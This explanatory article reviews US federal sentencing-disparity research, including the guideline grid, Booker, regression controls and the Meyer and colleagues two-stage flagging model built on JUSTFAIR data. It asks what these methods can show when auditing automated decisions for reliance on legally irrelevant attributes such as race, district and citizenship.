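# Testing automated decisions for reliance on legally irrelevant attributes: what carries over from US sentencing-disparity research

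## Federal sentencing, unwarranted disparity and automated decisions

Sentencing-disparity research uses statistics to study whether courts punish similar defendants differently and, if so, which facts about the defendant or the court are associated with the difference. Much of it concerns the US federal courts, which keep detailed records. The U.S. Sentencing Commission is the judicial-branch agency that writes the federal sentencing guidelines. Its *2025 Annual Report* counts more than 66,000 original sentencings for that year, and the Commission publishes case files, without names, going back to fiscal 2002. Researchers use such files to separate legally relevant factors, which the law allows a sentence to depend on, such as the severity of the offence, from legally irrelevant attributes, such as the defendant's race, which should make no difference.

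Lenders, benefit offices, tax authorities and courts now use software to make or advise on some decisions about people. Those people can complain, as a criminal defendant can, that the outcome depended on something that should not have counted. Whoever checks the complaint has a large set of past decisions but usually no independent record of what each decision should have been. Sentencing researchers have worked without such a record for decades, so their methods are a natural place to look for help.

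### How a federal sentence comes about

Before the first guidelines took effect on 1 November 1987, a federal judge could choose any term within a wide statutory range, and a parole commission later decided when to release the prisoner. Two people with similar crimes and records could serve very different terms. Congress responded with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which created the U.S. Sentencing Commission and required it to write guidelines. The Commission has since described eliminating unwarranted disparity as the Act's primary goal.

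*Federal Sentencing* (2025), a staff guide from the U.S. Sentencing Commission, describes the current process. About 97% of defendants plead guilty. A probation officer then interviews the defendant, investigates the offence and writes a presentence report, which sets out the facts, the defendant's background and a proposed guideline calculation. Prosecution and defence can object. The judge settles disputed facts, ordinarily by deciding whether they are more likely true than not, a much lower standard than the one a jury applies at trial.

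The calculation combines an offence level, which measures how serious the crime was, with a criminal history category, which measures the defendant's record. Together they determine one cell in a grid of 43 rows and six columns (Rhodes, Kling and colleagues, 2015, *Federal Sentencing Disparity*). The cell contains the guideline range, a minimum and maximum number of months.

The Commission's guide works through an imaginary bank robbery. Robbery starts at level 20. The robber took the money from a bank (+2), brandished a toy gun, which counts as a dangerous weapon (+3), and took $25,000 (+1). He had recruited and directed a getaway driver (+2), who was a minor (+2). He pleaded guilty in good time (−3), which leaves him at level 27. His old assault conviction is too old to count. A more recent drug conviction adds one criminal history point, and he gets two more because he was on probation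 for it when he robbed the bank. Three points put him in category II, where the range for level 27 is 78–97 months, well within the 0–240 months that the robbery statute allows.

The example dates from December 2025, and its loss step may already be out of date. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) revises the dollar amounts in the robbery table, and the Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2026) set 1 November 2026 as the effective date for that year's amendments unless Congress intervened. The same conduct can score differently under two editions of the manual, so comparisons of sentences across years need to account for such changes.

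For almost twenty years, judges had to sentence within the guideline range, with limited exceptions. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this in *United States v. Booker* (2005). A jury had convicted Freddie Booker on evidence that he had 92.5 grams of crack cocaine, which, with his criminal record, gave a range of 210–262 months. At sentencing, the judge found it more likely than not that he had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised the range to 360 months to life, and the judge sentenced Booker to 30 years. The Court held that binding guidelines of this kind violated the right to a jury trial. To remedy this, it struck out the provision that made them binding, which left them "effectively advisory".

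A judge must still calculate the range and take it into account. But the U.S. Code's *Imposition of a sentence*, section 3553 of title 18, calls for a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to serve the purposes of punishment, and lists further considerations that can justify going above or below the range. Lawyers call a sentence outside the range on these grounds a variance, and variances can be large. In *United States of America v. Malachi Mathias Moon Seals*, an appeals court opinion (Tymkovich, 2026), a man who had threatened members of Congress had a range of 33–41 months in prison, but the prosecution, the probation office and the defence all asked for probation, and the judge agreed.

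In fiscal 2025, judges sentenced within the guideline range in 51.5% of cases and varied from it in 31.2%, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*. In most of the remaining cases, defendants received reductions for helping prosecutors or joining an early-plea programme.

### What makes a disparity unwarranted

Disparity research examines the use of this discretion. One consideration in section 3553, listed at paragraph (a)(6), is the need to avoid "unwarranted sentence disparities" among defendants who have similar records and whose proven conduct is similar. The word "unwarranted" matters because the statute allows different sentences for different crimes. A court opinion reproduced by FindLaw likewise says that a sound claim of unwarranted disparity assumes "that apples are being compared to apples".

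Raw figures rarely meet that condition. In fiscal 2025, judges stayed within the guideline range in 11.8% of cases in the Northern District of California and 76.4% in the Western District of Texas. The two courts may have opposite attitudes to the guidelines, but they may also hear different kinds of cases. Nationally, judges stayed within the range in 69.8% of immigration cases and only 29.0% of drug-trafficking cases. The Western District of Texas lies on the Mexican border, and a court with many immigration cases would have a high rate even if its judges treated each type of crime exactly as judges elsewhere do.

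### Holding a factor fixed

The standard response is to control for the type of case. Suppose judges sentence ten people at offence level 20, five from Group A and five from Group B, and the only other recorded difference between them is criminal history. A U.S. Sentencing Commission table excerpt gives ranges of 33–41 months for criminal history category I and 41–51 months for category III. The prison sentences below are invented.

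| Criminal history | Group A (months) | Group B (months) | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category I | 34, 35, 37, 38 | 38 | 2 |
| Category III | 46 | 45, 47, 49, 51 | 2 |
| Everyone | average 38 | average 46 | 8 |

Group B's average sentence is eight months longer, but most of Group B has the heavier record. Among people with the same record, the gap is two months, and the difference in records accounts for the other six. Controlling for a factor means comparing people who share it.

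With ten people and one factor, pencil and paper will do. Real cases differ in dozens of ways and few match exactly, so researchers use regression, which fits a formula to all the cases at once. For the table above the formula is:

predicted months = 36 + 10 × (category III) + 2 × (Group B)

Each bracket is 1 if the description fits the person and 0 if it does not. The usual method picks the numbers that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. The 10 and the 2 are regression coefficients, which are the changes in the prediction when one input goes up by one and the others stay the same. The formula assumes the gap between the groups is the same for both kinds of record. That is true here, but in real data it is a simplification that somebody has to check.

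A residual is the actual sentence minus the predicted one. The Group B defendant who got 51 months had a predicted sentence of 48, so the residual is +3 months. Residuals tend to be large in real sentencing data. *Investigating sentence severity with judicial open data* (2021) fitted a regression with 27 inputs to the length of Dutch prison sentences, which accounted for about 39% of the variation. The rest could reflect facts that nobody coded, differences between judges, or chance, and the regression can't show how much each contributed. A large residual is therefore a reason to review a case, but only weak evidence that something is wrong with it.

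Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no such relationship. In the table, the correlation between belonging to Group B and being in category III is 0.6. Someone who knew only a defendant's record could guess the group correctly eight times in ten. An input that carries information about an attribute can serve as a proxy for it, letting a decision depend on the attribute indirectly.

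Researchers often use logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes, such as prison or probation. It works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose 10 in 100 Group A sentences are unusually harsh for their type of case, and 20 in 100 Group B sentences are. The odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 4, so Group B's odds are 2.25 times as high, an odds ratio of 2.25. Logistic regression fits a straight-line formula to the logarithm of the odds, and the coefficient for Group B would be the logarithm of 2.25, about 0.81. An unusually harsh sentence is only twice as likely in Group B, but readers often take an odds ratio of 2.25 to mean "2.25 times as likely". The gap between the two figures grows as the outcome becomes more common.

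The measured disparity depends on which cases are compared. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2023) found that over fiscal years 2017–2021 Black men received sentences 13.4% longer than White men. Among people sent to prison, who made up 94% of all cases, the difference was 4.7%. Much of the larger figure came from the earlier choice between prison and probation, since Black men were 23.4% less likely to get probation. An analysis of prison terms alone would leave out that part of the disparity. Researchers also disagree about which factors to control for, because some of them may already reflect unequal treatment.

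### Disparity, reliance and discrimination

Here, "disparity" means a difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause, so the eight-month gap and the two-month gap are both disparities. Rhodes and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the difference between Black and White offenders that remains after accounting for the apparent facts of the crime and the criminal record. They decline to attribute even this remaining difference to racial bias.

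A decision relies on an attribute if changing the attribute, or a proxy for it, would change the decision. The two-month gap would reflect reliance if judges added time because a defendant belonged to Group B or lived in a mostly Group B neighbourhood. It would not reflect reliance if Group B defendants had committed somewhat worse offences in ways the offence level doesn't capture. The table would look the same in all three cases. Reliance can also exist without disparity. If half the judges add two months for Group B and the other half subtract two months, the average gap can be zero even though every Group B sentence depends on the group.

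Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion, and which facts support it varies with the statute and the setting. US law generally distinguishes treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic from applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more. The main federal employment statute allows both kinds of claim, so an employer can be liable for a disparity that involves no reliance on race if the rule behind it lacks an adequate business reason. Conversely, a sentence that depends on which courthouse heard the case relies on an irrelevant factor, but discrimination law does not ordinarily protect people by courthouse. An audit can supply evidence of disparity or reliance, but statistics alone will not establish whether anyone broke the law.

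### The systems and what an auditor can see

Which statistical tool fits an automated decision system depends partly on what the system produces. Risk scores are numbers that courts use in bail, sentencing and parole decisions, usually to estimate whether a person will be arrested again or miss a court date (Meyer, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022, *Flipping the Script on Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*). *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) examined scores from COMPAS, one of the best-known risk assessment systems, in Broward County, Florida, where Black defendants scored 0.6 of a standard deviation higher than White defendants. The study then applied two hypothetical sentencing rules to the scores. The resulting sentences were longer on average for Black defendants, both among people who went on to reoffend and among those who did not, except in one felony category with few cases.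 These results show a clear disparity but do not identify which inputs produced it.

Other systems select people for investigation, for instance by ranking tax returns or benefit claims. The harm comes from being picked, and the agency learns little about the people it passes over. Systems that approve or refuse applications, such as those for loans or benefits, produce yes-or-no outcomes, which suit logistic regression.

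Language models that recommend decisions are harder to test because they take in free text and can return it too, so an auditor has to turn the answer into something countable. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) did this for sentences under Chinese criminal law. In one set of regressions, it converted every punishment to months, with life imprisonment at 400 and immediate execution at 600, and then took logarithms. Out of 65 labels describing the case, the study classed 32 as biased for Qwen2.5 72B Instruct and 24 for GLM 4. The conversion to months is a judgement call, and a different conversion could change the results.

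An outside auditor usually gets a log of cases, with some or all of the inputs and the output for each. Sometimes the auditor also gets query access, which means they can submit new cases and see the outputs. Auditors rarely get the model itself, with its parameters and training data. Sentencing researchers work mostly from records of real cases. Some have also asked judges to sentence hypothetical defendants on paper, though a judge may decide differently when nobody will actually go to prison. Researchers can't have a judge sentence a real defendant again with his race changed and no memory of the first sentencing. An auditor with query access can do something close to this with software, which makes software easier to study in this respect. An auditor who has only a log faces a problem much more like the sentencing researcher's.

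Meyer and colleagues built their method for a log of this kind. It flags federal sentences that are unusually long given their legally relevant factors, then predicts the flags from legally irrelevant attributes alone. It does not require ground truth, an independent record of the correct sentence, which is also missing for most automated decisions. The question is whether an audit designed the same way can show that a deployed AI system relies on legally irrelevant attributes, directly or through proxies, or only that outcomes differ.

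## The two-stage method: flag unusually long sentences, then model the flags

Federal records do not mark which sentences were unusually long, so Meyer and colleagues had to create that label themselves. Their first-stage model predicts each sentence from the legally relevant factors and estimates how much similar sentences vary. A sentence far enough above its prediction gets an outcome flag. They then fit a second-stage model to predict these flags from the legally irrelevant attributes.

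### The JUSTFAIR data

The sentences come from JUSTFAIR, a public database covering 2001 to 2018. It links sentences to judges, whose names the Sentencing Commission leaves out of its own files. To identify the judges, Ciocanel, Topaz and colleagues (2020, *JUSTFAIR*) matched each Commission record to a docket number in another government database, used that number to look up the judge's initials in the courts' electronic records, and matched the initials to a name. When they checked 157 cases against judicial opinions, they had the right judge in 154.

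The Commission's records have no docket numbers, so Ciocanel and colleagues matched records using the district, the month and year of sentencing, the prison term, the fine and the probation term, which both databases include. They kept a record only if exactly one record in the other database matched it. After this and the later steps, 595,850 of the original 1,265,688 records remained.

This could matter for a method that looks for unusual sentences. Suppose 30 people in a busy district each get six months in prison and no fine in the same month. None of them has a unique match, so all 30 drop out. Somebody who gets 37 months and a $2,500 fine that month probably stays in. JUSTFAIR therefore likely has too few ordinary sentences, although it is unclear by how much. It also has no cases from several districts, including the Southern District of Texas and the Northern District of Illinois,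 because their electronic dockets omit the judge's initials. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge sampling bias but consider it much less serious than in typical pretrial data, which cover only people a court released.

For the 57,080 sentences from 2016 and 2017, they sorted the variables into two lists. The legally relevant factors are the defendant's criminal history, details of the offence (such as the number of counts and any firearm charge), the guideline range and the adjustments behind it, and any statutory minimum or maximum. They chose factors that bear on a guideline calculation and left out some that were missing in too many cases.

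The legally irrelevant attributes are more varied. They include the defendant's race, ethnicity, age, gender, citizenship and education, the judge's race and gender, and the party of the president who appointed the judge. They also include circumstances of the case, such as the district, the month, and whether the Commission had received certain documents. According to the paper, two people who differ only in these attributes would ideally get the same sentence, though some of these classifications are debatable.

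A few very long sentences can distort a model's predictions for everyone else, so the team capped sentences at 540 months (45 years), which is about the 99.9th percentile. They also raised life imprisonment to 540 months from the 470 recorded in the original data. Where a case had no entry for certain offence-level increases, they assumed zero points. They fitted the models to 80% of the cases and used the other 20%, the test set, to check how well the models predicted new cases.

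### Predicting the sentence and its spread

The baseline is the range of sentences to expect given a case's legally relevant factors. Few cases match exactly on those factors, so a model has to estimate the baseline using information from similar cases.

Meyer and colleagues used heteroscedastic Bayesian additive regression trees. A regression tree is a series of yes/no questions that ends in a number. The questions might be whether the guideline minimum is below 60 months and then whether there was a firearm charge. *Density Regression with Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2021) describes each tree as a step function, because the prediction jumps when a case crosses a dividing line. One tree is crude, but the sum of many can fit a complicated pattern. *Heteroscedastic BART Using Multiplicative Regression Trees* (2017), which introduced the version used here, gives 200 trees as a typical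 choice for the original method. The researcher does not have to decide beforehand whether, say, a firearm adds more time for people with long records, because the trees can capture that from the data.

"Heteroscedastic" means that the spread of outcomes differs from case to case. The model adds the outputs of one set of trees to predict the average outcome, and multiplies the outputs of a second set to predict the variance (the square of the spread). The second set's outputs are all positive, so their product is too, as a variance has to be. For example, one tree might multiply the variance by 1.5 for one type of offence, and another by 0.7 for cases with a high statutory minimum.

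Put together, the model for a case with legally relevant factors x is:

Y(x) = f(x) + s(x)ξ

Y(x) is the sentence in months, f(x) is the expected sentence, and s(x) is the spread, measured as a standard deviation. ξ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A draw of ξ = 2 would mean a sentence two standard deviations above the sentence expected from the legally relevant factors.

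The software fits the trees in a "Bayesian" way, by generating many plausible versions of f and s. The team generated 10,100, discarded the first 100, and averaged the rest to get a single prediction and a single spread for each case. The flag depends only on these averages, so it doesn't account for how much less certain a prediction is when it rests on a handful of similar cases rather than thousands.

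### The flag rule

Let α be the share of sentences the rule should flag among cases with the same legally relevant factors. The cut-off q is the sentence length that a share α of those cases would exceed. Writing Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z, and dropping the x for brevity:

P(Y > q) = P(ξ > (q − f)/s) = 1 − Φ((q − f)/s) = α

Solving for q gives:

q = f + Φ⁻¹(1 − α) × s

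Meyer and colleagues set α at 0.1, a choice they call arbitrary. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the rule flags any sentence more than 1.28 standard deviations above its prediction. If the model predicts 12 months with a standard deviation of 4, the cut-off is 12 + 1.28 × 4, or about 17 months. If it predicts 120 months with a standard deviation of 30, the cut-off is about 158. The rule therefore flags an 18-month sentence in the first case, which is six months above the prediction, but not a 150-month sentence in the second, which is 30 months above.

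The formula printed in the paper has Φ⁻¹(α) where it should have Φ⁻¹(1 − α). At α = 0.1 the printed version gives −1.28, so an audit that copied it would put the cut-off for the 12-month case at about 7 months and flag roughly 90% of all sentences. The intended formula is clear because the paper defines an "especially lengthy" sentence as one above the 0.9 quantile, and the team flagged far fewer than 90% of cases.

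Letting the spread vary matters a lot, because with one spread for every case, the rule would flag any sentence that exceeded its prediction by some fixed number of months. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a person who gets five years when everyone else with the same legally relevant factors gets one month. A fixed margin wide enough for drug conspiracies and murders could miss this, and it would flag far too many of the longest sentences. The drawback of a varying spread is that flags can look odd side by side. If two cases both have predictions of 60 months but have spreads of 10 and 25 months, their cut-offs are about 73 and 92 months. A sentence of 75 months is then flagged in the first case, while a sentence of 90 months is not flagged in the second.

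### How well the first stage worked

The first-stage model's adjusted R², roughly the share of variation in sentence length that it accounts for, was 0.90 in the training data and 0.89 in the test set. The two figures are close, which suggests that the model was not just memorising the training cases. The figure for the Dutch regression described earlier was only 0.39, but the American model's inputs included the guideline range and the statutory limits, which judges start from.

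A model with a high R² can still make large errors in individual cases. If sentences had a standard deviation of 60 months, an R² of 0.89 would leave a typical error of about 20 months. Some of that error could come from facts the judge knew but the database lacks, such as what emerged at a hearing or during plea bargaining.

The cut-off should have flagged 10% of sentences, but it flagged about 6% in both the training data and the test set. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the model slightly overestimates the spread. If sentences followed a bell curve around their predictions, the overestimate would be about 20%. The bell curve may instead be the wrong shape. Many judges choose the bottom of the guideline range or the statutory minimum, so most sentences may fall close to their predictions and a few far away. Those few would inflate the spread, and fewer than 10% of cases would then exceed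 the cut-off. In either case, a flag does not literally mark the top 10% of similar cases.

The flags were spread fairly evenly across guideline ranges, except that they were more common in the longest ranges, which the paper attributes to the treatment of life sentences. Flagged sentences fell above, within and below the guideline range. A sentence below the range can be flagged because judges usually go even lower in similar cases. The baseline is judges' actual practice, which may itself be too harsh, and the paper concedes that there is no undisputed standard for what counts as too long.

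### What a yes/no flag throws away

Turning a residual into a flag discards most of the detail. With a cut-off of 158 months, sentences of 159 and 400 months get the same flag, while neither 60 nor 157 months gets one. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge this loss, which they accepted because the risk assessments they wanted to imitate usually predict yes-or-no outcomes.

It is possible to put a rough number on the cost. Suppose residuals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and one group's sentences are all higher by a small amount d. An auditor who compares average residuals is looking for a gap of d, against a variance of 1 per case. An auditor who compares flag rates is looking for a gap of about 0.175d, where 0.175 is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off. The variance of a single flag is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Statistical precision depends on the squared gap divided by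 the variance, which gives:

averages: d² / 1 = d²

flags: (0.175d)² / 0.09 ≈ 0.34d²

The flags therefore keep about a third of the information, so the second auditor needs nearly three times as many cases to detect the same gap. At a flag rate of 6%, the flags keep about a quarter.

This calculation assumes that the disadvantage is small and affects everyone in the group. Flags detect unequal treatment better if it takes the form of occasional extreme sentences, because an average mixes those with thousands of ordinary ones. An auditor who has the residuals can examine both the flags and the average, so there is little reason to keep only the flags unless the purpose, as here, is to build something that resembles an existing risk score.

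### Predicting the flags

The second-stage model is a logistic regression:

Pr(flag) = logit⁻¹(Zβ)

Z stands for a person's legally irrelevant attributes and β for their coefficients. The function logit⁻¹ converts the weighted total from log-odds to a probability. Offence severity and criminal history do not appear because the first-stage model already used them to set the baseline.

The team estimated β with LASSO regression. Ordinary logistic regression picks the coefficients that make the observed flags most probable. LASSO also penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, so an attribute gets a non-zero coefficient only if it improves the fit by enough to outweigh the penalty. This helps when there are many possible inputs, as there are here, because each of dozens of districts can have its own coefficient.

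The researcher chooses the size of the penalty. Meyer and colleagues divided the training data into ten parts, repeatedly fitted the model to nine and tested it on the tenth, and kept the penalty with the highest AUC. The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen flagged sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen unflagged one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

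The model's AUC on the test set was 0.64. It would have done about as well with other cut-offs, since the AUC was 0.63 when the rule aimed to flag the top 25%. The paper uses Desmarais and Singh's scale for criminal justice risk assessments, on which 0.64 just qualifies as "good", the same grade as the median result for COMPAS.

The team also sorted the test cases into five equal groups by predicted risk of a flag. People in the top fifth had flagged sentences about four times as often as people in the bottom fifth (roughly 12% against 3%), and about twice as often as the 6% average. Legally irrelevant attributes therefore help predict who gets a flag, but they are a weak guide to any one person's result, since almost nine in ten people in the top fifth had no flag. The paper gives the largest standard error for these rates as 0.0001, which looks like a mistake. With about 2,220 people in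 each group, the usual formula gives around 0.007 for a rate of 12%. Even with that larger error, the gap between the top and bottom fifths is far too large to be chance.

### Reading the coefficients

The coefficients show which attributes matter, which an overall score does not. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. The last column of the table below applies each odds ratio to a person who would otherwise have a 6% chance of being flagged.

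| Attribute | Coefficient | Odds ratio | A 6% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| District with the largest coefficient | 0.817 | 2.26 | 12.6% |
| Indictment-document indicator | 0.808 | 2.24 | 12.5% |
| How the case ended | 0.253 | 1.29 | 7.6% |
| Race (one category) | 0.191 | 1.21 | 7.2% |
| Hispanic origin | 0.038 | 1.04 | 6.2% |
| Gender | −0.004 | 1.00 | 6.0% |
| Detention before sentencing (larger of two) | −0.352 | 0.70 | 4.3% |
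| Presentence-report indicator | −0.56 | 0.57 | 3.5% |

The coefficient of 0.191 for race is hard to interpret because Meyer and colleagues do not identify the racial category it applies to. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Variable Codebook for Individual Offenders* (2017) lists separate codes for White, Black, American Indian, Asian or Pacific Islander and multiracial defendants, among others, and one for cases where the documents give no information on race. Only one category has a non-zero coefficient. It may well be the one for Black defendants, which would fit earlier research, but the published table does not confirm this. Hispanic origin is a separate field, so a defendant coded as White may be Hispanic.

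Location seems to matter more. Eleven districts have non-zero coefficients, ranging from −0.062 to 0.817. In the district with the largest coefficient, the odds of a flag are more than doubled, other things being equal. This may not be the full difference between two courts, because a defendant's score also adds any coefficients that apply for the judicial circuit (the regional group to which a district belongs) and for the combination of circuit and the appointing president's party.

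The two document indicators are the strangest entries. According to the codebook, they record whether the Commission received the indictment (or an equivalent charging document) and the presentence report, and whether these were complete. It is hard to see why a judge would give a longer sentence because of which documents reached the Commission. Yet the coefficient for the indictment indicator is almost the same as that for the most extreme district and more than four times that for race.

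Missing data may explain this result. The Commission takes many details of the guideline calculation from the presentence report. If the report is missing or incomplete, some of those details may be blank, and the team converted certain blanks to zero points. A serious offence would then look milder in the data, so the first-stage model would predict too short a sentence and could flag an ordinary one as unusually long. That would be consistent with the negative coefficient if it belongs to cases with a complete report, though this is also unclear from the published table. Differences in how districts file their documents could also contribute. In either case, the coefficient would not be evidence of the judge's reasons.

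### Why these are predictions and not tests of discrimination

The LASSO penalty makes coefficients poor evidence about any one attribute. In the simplest setting, an ordinary regression with uncorrelated inputs on the same scale, it moves every coefficient toward zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount were 0.1, a coefficient of 0.29 would become 0.19, and one of 0.08 would become zero. The true association between race and the flags could therefore be stronger than 0.191 suggests. It could also be weaker or absent, since a penalty chosen for good prediction often leaves in a few attributes that are associated with the outcome only by chance. The paper gives no standard errors for the coefficients, so readers can't tell from the table which is the case.

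The coefficients of zero, for age, citizenship and the judge's race and gender, are just as hard to interpret. When two attributes overlap, LASSO may keep one and drop the other because it adds little to the prediction. Citizenship, for example, probably overlaps with district, Hispanic origin and detention before sentencing. Its zero means that the model can predict about as well without it, but judges could still be treating non-citizens more harshly. The coefficient for the defendant's gender is almost zero too, even though Meyer and colleagues cite earlier research that found gender disparities in federal sentencing.

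The AUC has a different problem. It measures how well all the attributes together predict the flags, so a model could reach 0.64 through race, or through districts and missing paperwork with race playing no part. Before looking at the coefficients, the team realised they had included an attribute that they did not believe was related to unjustified disparity. They removed it, and the AUC hardly changed. They preferred the model without it because they judged that the attribute did not belong there, which the AUC could not have shown.

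An auditor interested in race could improve on this analysis with the same data by choosing that attribute in advance, estimating its coefficient without a penalty, and reporting a margin of error. This would test whether flags are associated with race among otherwise similar defendants, but an association would not establish reliance on race. The estimated association can also be biased when race is correlated with the factors in the first-stage model.

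### What the authors built it for

Courts use risk assessments to estimate the danger that a defendant poses to the public. Meyer and colleagues wanted to estimate the danger that the system poses to the defendant, not to build an audit. They suggest that a public defender could use the predicted risk when preparing for a sentencing hearing or weighing a plea offer, and that a judge could use it to give a case extra review.

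The other proposed uses come after sentencing. The First Step Act of 2018 allows federal prisoners to ask a court directly for a shorter sentence in "extraordinary and compelling" circumstances. A prisoner could use the first-stage model alone to show how far the sentence departs from those in similar cases, and the second-stage model to identify irrelevant attributes that may have influenced it. The models could also help identify candidates for presidential clemency. Recent clemency has tended to favour groups such as non-violent drug offenders, whereas the first-stage model can flag unusually long sentences for any crime, including violent ones.

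The team also wanted the project to make people question existing risk assessments, so they deliberately followed that field's conventions, including the yes-or-no outcome and the five risk groups. They expected people to object to the result and hoped those people would then apply the same objections to the tools that courts already use on defendants. Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, the same four researchers (Horowitz, Lum and colleagues) call the model a prototype. They add that meeting the field's validation standards does not mean that their tool or any other is good or improves people's lives.

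Most of these uses need only a prediction. A defender who learns that a client faces a high risk of an unusually long sentence can prepare for it, whatever the cause of the risk. But the document indicators are a problem for these uses, because the Commission gathers the documents after sentencing and nobody could know their status beforehand. The model would also need refitting as the guidelines change, since it reflects sentencing practice in 2016 and 2017.

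An audit makes a stronger claim, because an auditor who reports that a court or a piece of software relies on race is saying what causes the association between race and its decisions. A coefficient that might come from missing paperwork cannot support that claim. The good predictive performance that Meyer and colleagues report does not justify using the two-stage method for an audit.

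## Which attributes are legally irrelevant

To show that a court or a piece of software relies on legally irrelevant attributes, an auditor needs a defensible list of them. Meyer and colleagues justified their list by saying that its attributes are "not pertinent to the charge". Legal relevance is broader, though, because Section 3553 also tells judges to consider the defendant's history and characteristics, many of which have nothing to do with the charge.

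### A definition

An attribute is legally irrelevant to a decision if the law governing that decision does not allow the decision-maker to treat people differently because of it. The law may name the attribute and forbid its use, as it often does with race, or it may list all the permitted grounds and leave the attribute out. If a benefit depends only on income, household size and residence, an applicant's hair colour is irrelevant even though no statute mentions it.

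The same attribute can be relevant to one decision and irrelevant to another. A pension plan can use age to decide who gets a retirement pension, but a US employer generally may not fire somebody for being 60. The definition also leaves room for discretion. Two judges can lawfully give 40 and 46 months to defendants with identical offences and records, as long as the reason for the extra six months isn't an irrelevant attribute.

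Legally irrelevant attributes can be good predictors. In a 1978 case against the Los Angeles water department, the Supreme Court accepted that women live longer than men on average, which makes their pensions more expensive. It still held that the department broke employment law by making women pay about 15% more into the pension fund. Showing that race or sex improves a model's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model may use it. A factor can also be legally relevant without predicting anything. A larger loss raises a robber's guideline range whether or not it predicts his future conduct, because a sentence is partly a punishment for harm already done.

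Legal irrelevance also differs from moral arbitrariness. Nobody chooses a traumatic childhood, yet a judge may take one into account. *The New Lawlessness in Sentencing* (2026) criticises the guidelines for almost entirely neglecting such facts. An employer who refused to hire supporters of a rival football team would act arbitrarily, but probably no law in most of the US forbids it.

### Personal characteristics in the guidelines

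The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) restates the instructions on personal characteristics that Congress gave when it created the Commission. The guidelines must be "entirely neutral" as to race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status. They must also reflect the "general inappropriateness" of considering education, vocational skills, employment record, family ties and community ties when recommending a prison term or its length. Congress told the Commission to consider age, along with factors such as mental and physical condition, to the extent that it is relevant.

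Congress's list includes creed but not religion. Until 2025 the manual also contained a policy statement that listed religion separately and under which none of these characteristics was relevant to a sentence. The Commission then removed its policy statements on specific personal characteristics, along with the provisions for "departures" from the guideline range. It intended the change not to affect outcomes, since judges can still use a variance to rely on facts they would have relied on under the old provisions. Personal characteristics are not among the listed topics of the seven amendments proposed for November 2026 (Resch 2026, *U.S. Sentencing Commission*).

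All these limits bind the Commission when it writes guidelines, but according to the manual, they do not apply to the sentencing court, which may consider the "widest possible breadth of information" about a defendant. The Constitution is what stops a judge from adding time because of race. It gives much weaker protection against added time because of poverty, so the rule against counting socioeconomic status seems less secure now that the policy statement is gone.

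This complicates the 2022 list, which includes age and education. A judge may lawfully show leniency to a 75-year-old, or to someone who earned a diploma while awaiting sentencing. If the second-stage model had shown that young or less educated defendants had more flags, that would not have proved that judges were using a forbidden reason.

### Hard cases from the 2022 list

Federal criminal law is national, and location alone is no reason for a longer sentence. The court district so belongs on the irrelevant list, provided the baseline includes the local factors that the law recognises. Congress told the Commission to consider how the community views an offence and how common the offence currently is there, and a judge facing a local wave of carjackings might reason the same way. Prosecutors in some districts also run early-disposition programmes, which offer shorter sentences to defendants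 who plead guilty quickly. Two people with the same offence and record can therefore lawfully get different sentences in different districts. If the first-stage model leaves out the early-disposition reduction, districts without a programme will look harsh.

Plea agreements are harder to classify. Prosecutors would call them relevant because they offer leniency in exchange for the plea, and under one type of agreement a judge who accepts the deal must impose the agreed sentence. Defence lawyers would reply that a court may not punish anyone for going to trial. A court may give a discount for pleading guilty, however, and a discount and a penalty can produce exactly the same gap in the data. Meyer and colleagues treat the agreement as irrelevant but the guideline reduction for accepting responsibility as relevant. Their baseline therefore includes part of the discount, and the coefficient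 for the agreement captures the rest, including concessions that prosecutors made in private.

Detention before sentencing raises a similar difficulty. Courts detain people who seem dangerous or likely to flee, and protecting the public is also one of the purposes of a sentence, so a prosecutor could argue that the facts behind the detention should count again at sentencing. A defence lawyer could answer that detention is not evidence of guilt, and that another judge might have released the same person. Both have a point, because the danger a person poses is relevant to the sentence even though their custody status is not. An auditor can separate the effects of the two only if the log records the danger independently of custody status.

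Whether citizenship is legally relevant depends on the crime. Only a non-citizen can commit the offence of re-entering the country after deportation, so citizenship status is part of that crime. It is not part of the crime of fraud, though a defence lawyer may argue that deportation is an extra penalty that justifies less time in prison. National origin is on Congress's neutral list, but courts generally treat citizenship separately. A single coefficient for citizenship across all crimes mixes these situations, so an auditor would do better to exclude re-entry cases.

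Missing paperwork is legally irrelevant, but no judge can have relied on it, because the Commission collects the documents after sentencing. A statistician would still want to keep the indicator for missing documents to find cases with incomplete data. It needs its own category, separate from attributes such as race that a decision-maker could have seen.

### Decisions without an official list

Sentencing has an unusual amount of written guidance on which attributes are legally relevant. Public benefits come close, since legislation usually fixes who qualifies. For health insurance sold to individuals, federal law lets premiums vary only with age, tobacco use, location and the number of people covered. But most private decision-makers, including lenders and employers, may use any fact that no law forbids, so an auditor starts with a few protected traits and no guidance on thousands of other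 possible inputs.

| Setting | Traits protected by the main federal laws |
|---|---|
| Employment | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, age from 40, genetic information |
| Credit | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, marital status, age, income from public assistance, use of consumer-credit rights |
| Housing | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, having children in the household |
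| Insurance | Mostly left to the states, and varies with the type of policy |

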